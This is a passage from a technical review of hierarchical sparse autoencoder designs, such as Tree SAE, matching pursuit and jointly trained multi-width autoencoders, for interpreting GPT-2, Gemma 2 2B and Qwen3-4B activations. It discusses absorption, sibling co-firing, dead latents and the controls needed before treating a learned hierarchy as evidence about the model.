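*Tree SAE* found much less favorable results for matching pursuit on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of about 24,600 latents. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction among the designs tested, but it did worse than a TopK autoencoder on both absorption and splitting. Its decoder directions were also more similar to one another, and its latents were less interpretable.

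Although their rankings differ, both papers found good reconstruction and more overlap across the whole dictionary. *Tree SAE* treats the overlap as a fault because it may mean that latents represent combinations, while *From Flat to Hierarchical* accepts it as long as similar latents don't fire together.

Absorption is the real difference between the GPT-2 tests and the artificial ones, and the limit on how many latents can fire may explain it. Only the GPT-2 tests capped the number of latents available for each input. Under a cap, a whole-child latent covers the parent and the child-specific part in one step and leaves the other steps for the rest of the activation. The first-letter concept is also weak compared with the rest of a word's activation, so a latent for the whole word will usually outscore the letter latent on the first step.

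Running matching pursuit on the artificial hierarchy with a strict limit on steps would test this explanation. If absorption appeared as the limit tightened, the method's success on artificial data would be weak evidence of how it behaves on a language model. If absorption didn't appear, the cause might be something in the GPT-2 activations, such as parent and child features whose strengths rise and fall together.

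### A small subspace for each parent's children

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* builds the family into the network. A TopK autoencoder chooses 32 parent latents for each token. Each parent has its own small autoencoder, which projects the activation into a few dimensions, picks one child and maps that child's contribution back to the full space. The output is the sum over the active parents j of

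zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼcⱼ

where zⱼdⱼ is the parent's contribution, cⱼ is the child's vector in the small subspace and Uⱼ is the matrix that maps it back.

This design guarantees that a child is active only with its parent and that two siblings are never active together. An active parent normally activates a child even when none is relevant, so we have to look at how strongly the child is active. When the researchers applied the design to Gemma 2 2B's unembedding vectors, most child activations were weak, but "Chicago" strongly activated a Midwestern-states child under a parent for US states.

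The geometry is more restricted than Park and colleagues' theory requires. A parent with 16 children gives them four dimensions to share, and one with 64 gives them eight. The average squared cosine between n vectors in k dimensions is at least

(n − k)/(k(n − 1))

which is 0.20 for 16 children in four dimensions. The typical sibling cosine must therefore be about 0.45 or more in size, although it can be positive or negative. A simplex with 16 corners would need 15 dimensions, so this design can't represent 16 mutually exclusive children as the theory describes them.

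The design leaves the angle between a parent and its own children's subspace free to vary. One of its penalties encourages orthogonality, but only between the encoder of one parent and the decoder of another. These autoencoders therefore allow a fair test of hierarchical orthogonality.

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the design reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, and absorption rose more slowly with width. The better reconstruction is partly due to the extra child latents. In a test on 1,000 translated English passages, the English and French versions shared about 3.8 of their eight strongest latents on the last token, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary autoencoder. This suggests that the parent latents are somewhat less tied to one language.

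### Children that need their parent to fire

*Tree SAE* also lets a child fire only when its parent does, but it allows several siblings to fire at once and doesn't confine them to a small subspace. It arranges its latents in two or four layers. In the two-layer version, 6,144 latents can act as parents for the other 18,432. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first layer has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and each further layer has to improve the reconstruction.

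The researchers give a proof of why the extra reconstruction helps. Suppose a parent and child both fire for a concept with direction d*. Let Sₚ and S꜀ be the cosines between d* and their decoder directions, and let k be the cosine between the two decoder directions. If k is small and both activations are as good as possible, the two-layer loss is about

2 − 2Sₚ² − S꜀² + 2kSₚS꜀

With the ordinary loss, the first two terms are 1 − Sₚ². If a child matches the concept perfectly, an unrelated parent then doesn't increase the ordinary loss, whereas the two-layer loss would be 1. Training with the two-layer loss therefore tends to align the parent with the child's concept. But the two-layer loss is also zero if the parent represents the concept perfectly and the child contributes nothing, so the proof doesn't guarantee a useful pair.

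*Tree SAE* compared designs by sampling 100 parents from each autoencoder and counting how many of their links passed both the coverage and reconstruction conditions. Its autoencoder had substantially more passing pairs than the TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders, and its built-in links did slightly better than links inferred from firing patterns. This shows that the training works as intended, but it's weaker evidence that GPT-2 has more hierarchy than the other autoencoders recovered, because the firing rule guarantees one condition and the loss favors the other.

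The siblings fired together less than 3.0% of the time, which the firing rule doesn't require. Whether that rate is low depends on whether it is a percentage of each child's firings or of the parent's. At an L0 of 32, about 26 parents and six children fire on a token. With three children per parent, an average child would fire on about 6/(26 × 3), or 8%, of its parent's tokens. If siblings fired independently, they would fire together on about 8% of each child's tokens but only 0.6% of the parent's. A rate just under 3% would therefore be below chance as a percentage of each child's firings and above chance as a percentage of the parent's. These baselines are rough because parents have different numbers of children.

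### What the child's encoder detects

The paper's encoder proof, discussed earlier, implies that a child's encoder direction is roughly d꜀ − kdₚ. This vector is orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction because the child has to detect only what the parent leaves unexplained. Matching pursuit implicitly uses the same vector when it picks the parent first and the child second.

The published proof uses one concept direction at a time, which determines only the encoder's dot product with that direction. Determining the whole encoder would require enough different directions. Even then, the result holds for any angle between the two decoder directions. A good least-squares fit produces an encoder orthogonal to the parent, so this orthogonality isn't evidence that the model's concepts are orthogonal.

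The researchers plotted some families to see whether the encoder directions point towards the right activations. For each parent, they took activations on which its children fired, projected them onto their two main axes of variation and drew the children's encoder directions on the same plane. In two of the three examples, the directions pointed towards the matching clusters. In the third, the direction for latent 19497 pointed the opposite way.

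We should expect most of these plots to succeed, because a latent usually has a higher score on the tokens where it fires than on its siblings' tokens. In the full space, its encoder therefore points from the average activation on its siblings' tokens towards the average on its own. A two-dimensional plot can leave out the part of the space that makes this true. The paper similarly attributes such failures to clusters that the plot doesn't separate or to siblings whose firings overlap. The plots therefore show whether two dimensions capture a family's differences, more than whether the family is real.

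### Dead latents

A child latent assigned to the wrong parent may never fire, and a latent that never fires gets almost no training signal. *Tree SAE* therefore reassigns dead children during training. It gives more children to parents with a large accumulated error, which are those that fire often or leave much of the activation unexplained. Halfway through training, it detaches any children that are still dead from their parents so that they can fire freely.

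The paper lists a high number of dead latents as a limitation, yet in one experiment reassignment reduced them to almost none in every layer. Without reassignment, 8% of the third layer stayed dead. The main autoencoders may have more dead latents because they used an extra loss to revive them only in the first layer, while that experiment used it in every layer. Limiting the loss to the first layer improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. A dead latent can't fire with its siblings, so counts of siblings and their co-firing should include only live latents.

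### Links between autoencoders of different widths

The designs described so far put parents and children in one dictionary. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead trained four autoencoders together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and linked latents in each one to parents in the next narrower one. These cross-width parents don't share a sparsity budget with their children.

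Each latent has at most one parent, and the 20% with the weakest matches have none. The links can change every 5,000 training steps. The researchers chose the links by the similarity of encoder directions, but decoder directions and co-firing worked about equally well. Encoder similarity is a poor measure of which latents are related within one dictionary, but here each autoencoder has to detect the whole concept by itself.

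Training penalizes the difference between the parent's contribution and the total from its children:

‖zₚdₚ − (z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ)‖²

If only one child fires, the difference is zero only when the child has the parent's direction and adds the same amount. The penalty therefore pulls children towards their parent, whereas a Matryoshka loss favors children that leave out the parent's direction. The penalty's weight is only 0.01, so the children can still differ. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with its children's at a rate of 5%, so that either can be used in the reconstruction.

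As a baseline, Luo and colleagues trained the four autoencoders separately and linked their latents afterwards. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| | Trained together | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parent fires when a child fires | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| A given child fires when its parent fires | 0.432 | 0.343 |
| Mismatch between the parent and "any child fires" (lower is better) | 21.3 | 36.1 |
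| Variance explained | 0.713 | 0.714 |

The baseline column is more informative about the language model. In it, a parent fires on 66% of the tokens where its child fires, while an average latent in even the narrowest autoencoder fires on only 2.4% of all tokens. Joint training raised the 66% by 11 percentage points without noticeably hurting reconstruction. A control with random parents that fire as often as the real ones would still be useful, because some latents fire much more than average.

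The same method gave a weaker hierarchy on Qwen3-4B, where a parent fired on only 35% of its children's tokens, up from 31% in the baseline. So the penalty can't create strong nesting by itself. The difference may come from the model's concepts or from the scale of its activations. The autoencoders explained 98.8% of the variance in Qwen3-4B with about 50 latents per token, which could mean that a few very large directions dominate the error.

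Sibling features fired together no more often than in separately trained autoencoders, although their activations formed neighboring clusters in UMAP plots. Joint training also halved the absorption score at the largest width, from 0.156 to 0.078, though Luo and colleagues hadn't designed the method to reduce absorption. Training a parent to match the sum of its children may make it less likely that the parent fails to fire when a child does.

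### Is an imposed hierarchy evidence about the model?

If an autoencoder's design guarantees a property, finding that property is not evidence about what the language model represents. The table separates the guaranteed properties from those that training could have changed.

| Design | Guaranteed | Could have turned out differently |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Shorter lists are contained in longer ones | Which latents form families, their angles and when they fire |
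| Matching pursuit | The residual is orthogonal to the latest latent chosen | The angles between latents and whether parents fire with their children |
| Small subspaces | Every child needs its parent, and siblings never fire together | The angle between the parent and its children's subspace |
| *Tree SAE* | Every child needs its parent, until training releases dead children | The parent–child angle and how often siblings fire together |
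| Linked widths | Each latent has at most one parent | How often parents and children fire together, and their angles |

*Tree SAE* reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders did, which is some indirect evidence that many of its parent-child links fit the data. If a parent's tokens had nothing to do with its child's concept, requiring the parent to fire would block the child on many tokens where that concept appears. But a parent that fires on 20% of tokens, such as the uninterpretable one described earlier, restricts its children only mildly. Comparing the learned tree with a random tree whose parents fire equally often would show how much the particular links matter.

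The same comparison could use activations from an untrained model, or artificial data whose concepts are independent. Nonsense categories reproduced much of the geometry that Park and colleagues first reported, so it would be risky to trust a learned tree without a similar control. A language model's judgment that the links make sense isn't enough either. In Luo and colleagues' test, the judge saw mostly a latent's strongest examples, so it could miss weak firings on unrelated tokens.

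Angles need particular caution because different dictionaries can reconstruct the input equally well, and which one an autoencoder learns depends on its training loss. But the tree can't be the only cause of the near-orthogonal pairs in *Tree SAE*, since the ordinary TopK dictionary had them too.

A family would also be more convincing if it reappeared after retraining. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a stable set of latents in Gemma 2 2B. After each of seven training runs, they estimated how much each broad latent affected the model's next-token predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total. They carried only those latents' encoder directions into the next run and reinitialized everything else. The last two selections shared 197 latents, out of a dictionary of about 65,000.

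The other latents were not necessarily accidents of training, because the selection considered only the retained latents and the broadest group, and it measured influence on predictions instead of repeatability. The 197 latents were also not independent rediscoveries, since Martin-Linares and Ling froze their encoder directions between runs. A more direct test for split families would be to train the same design from several random starts, count how many parent–child links reappear, and check whether their angles and firing patterns do too.
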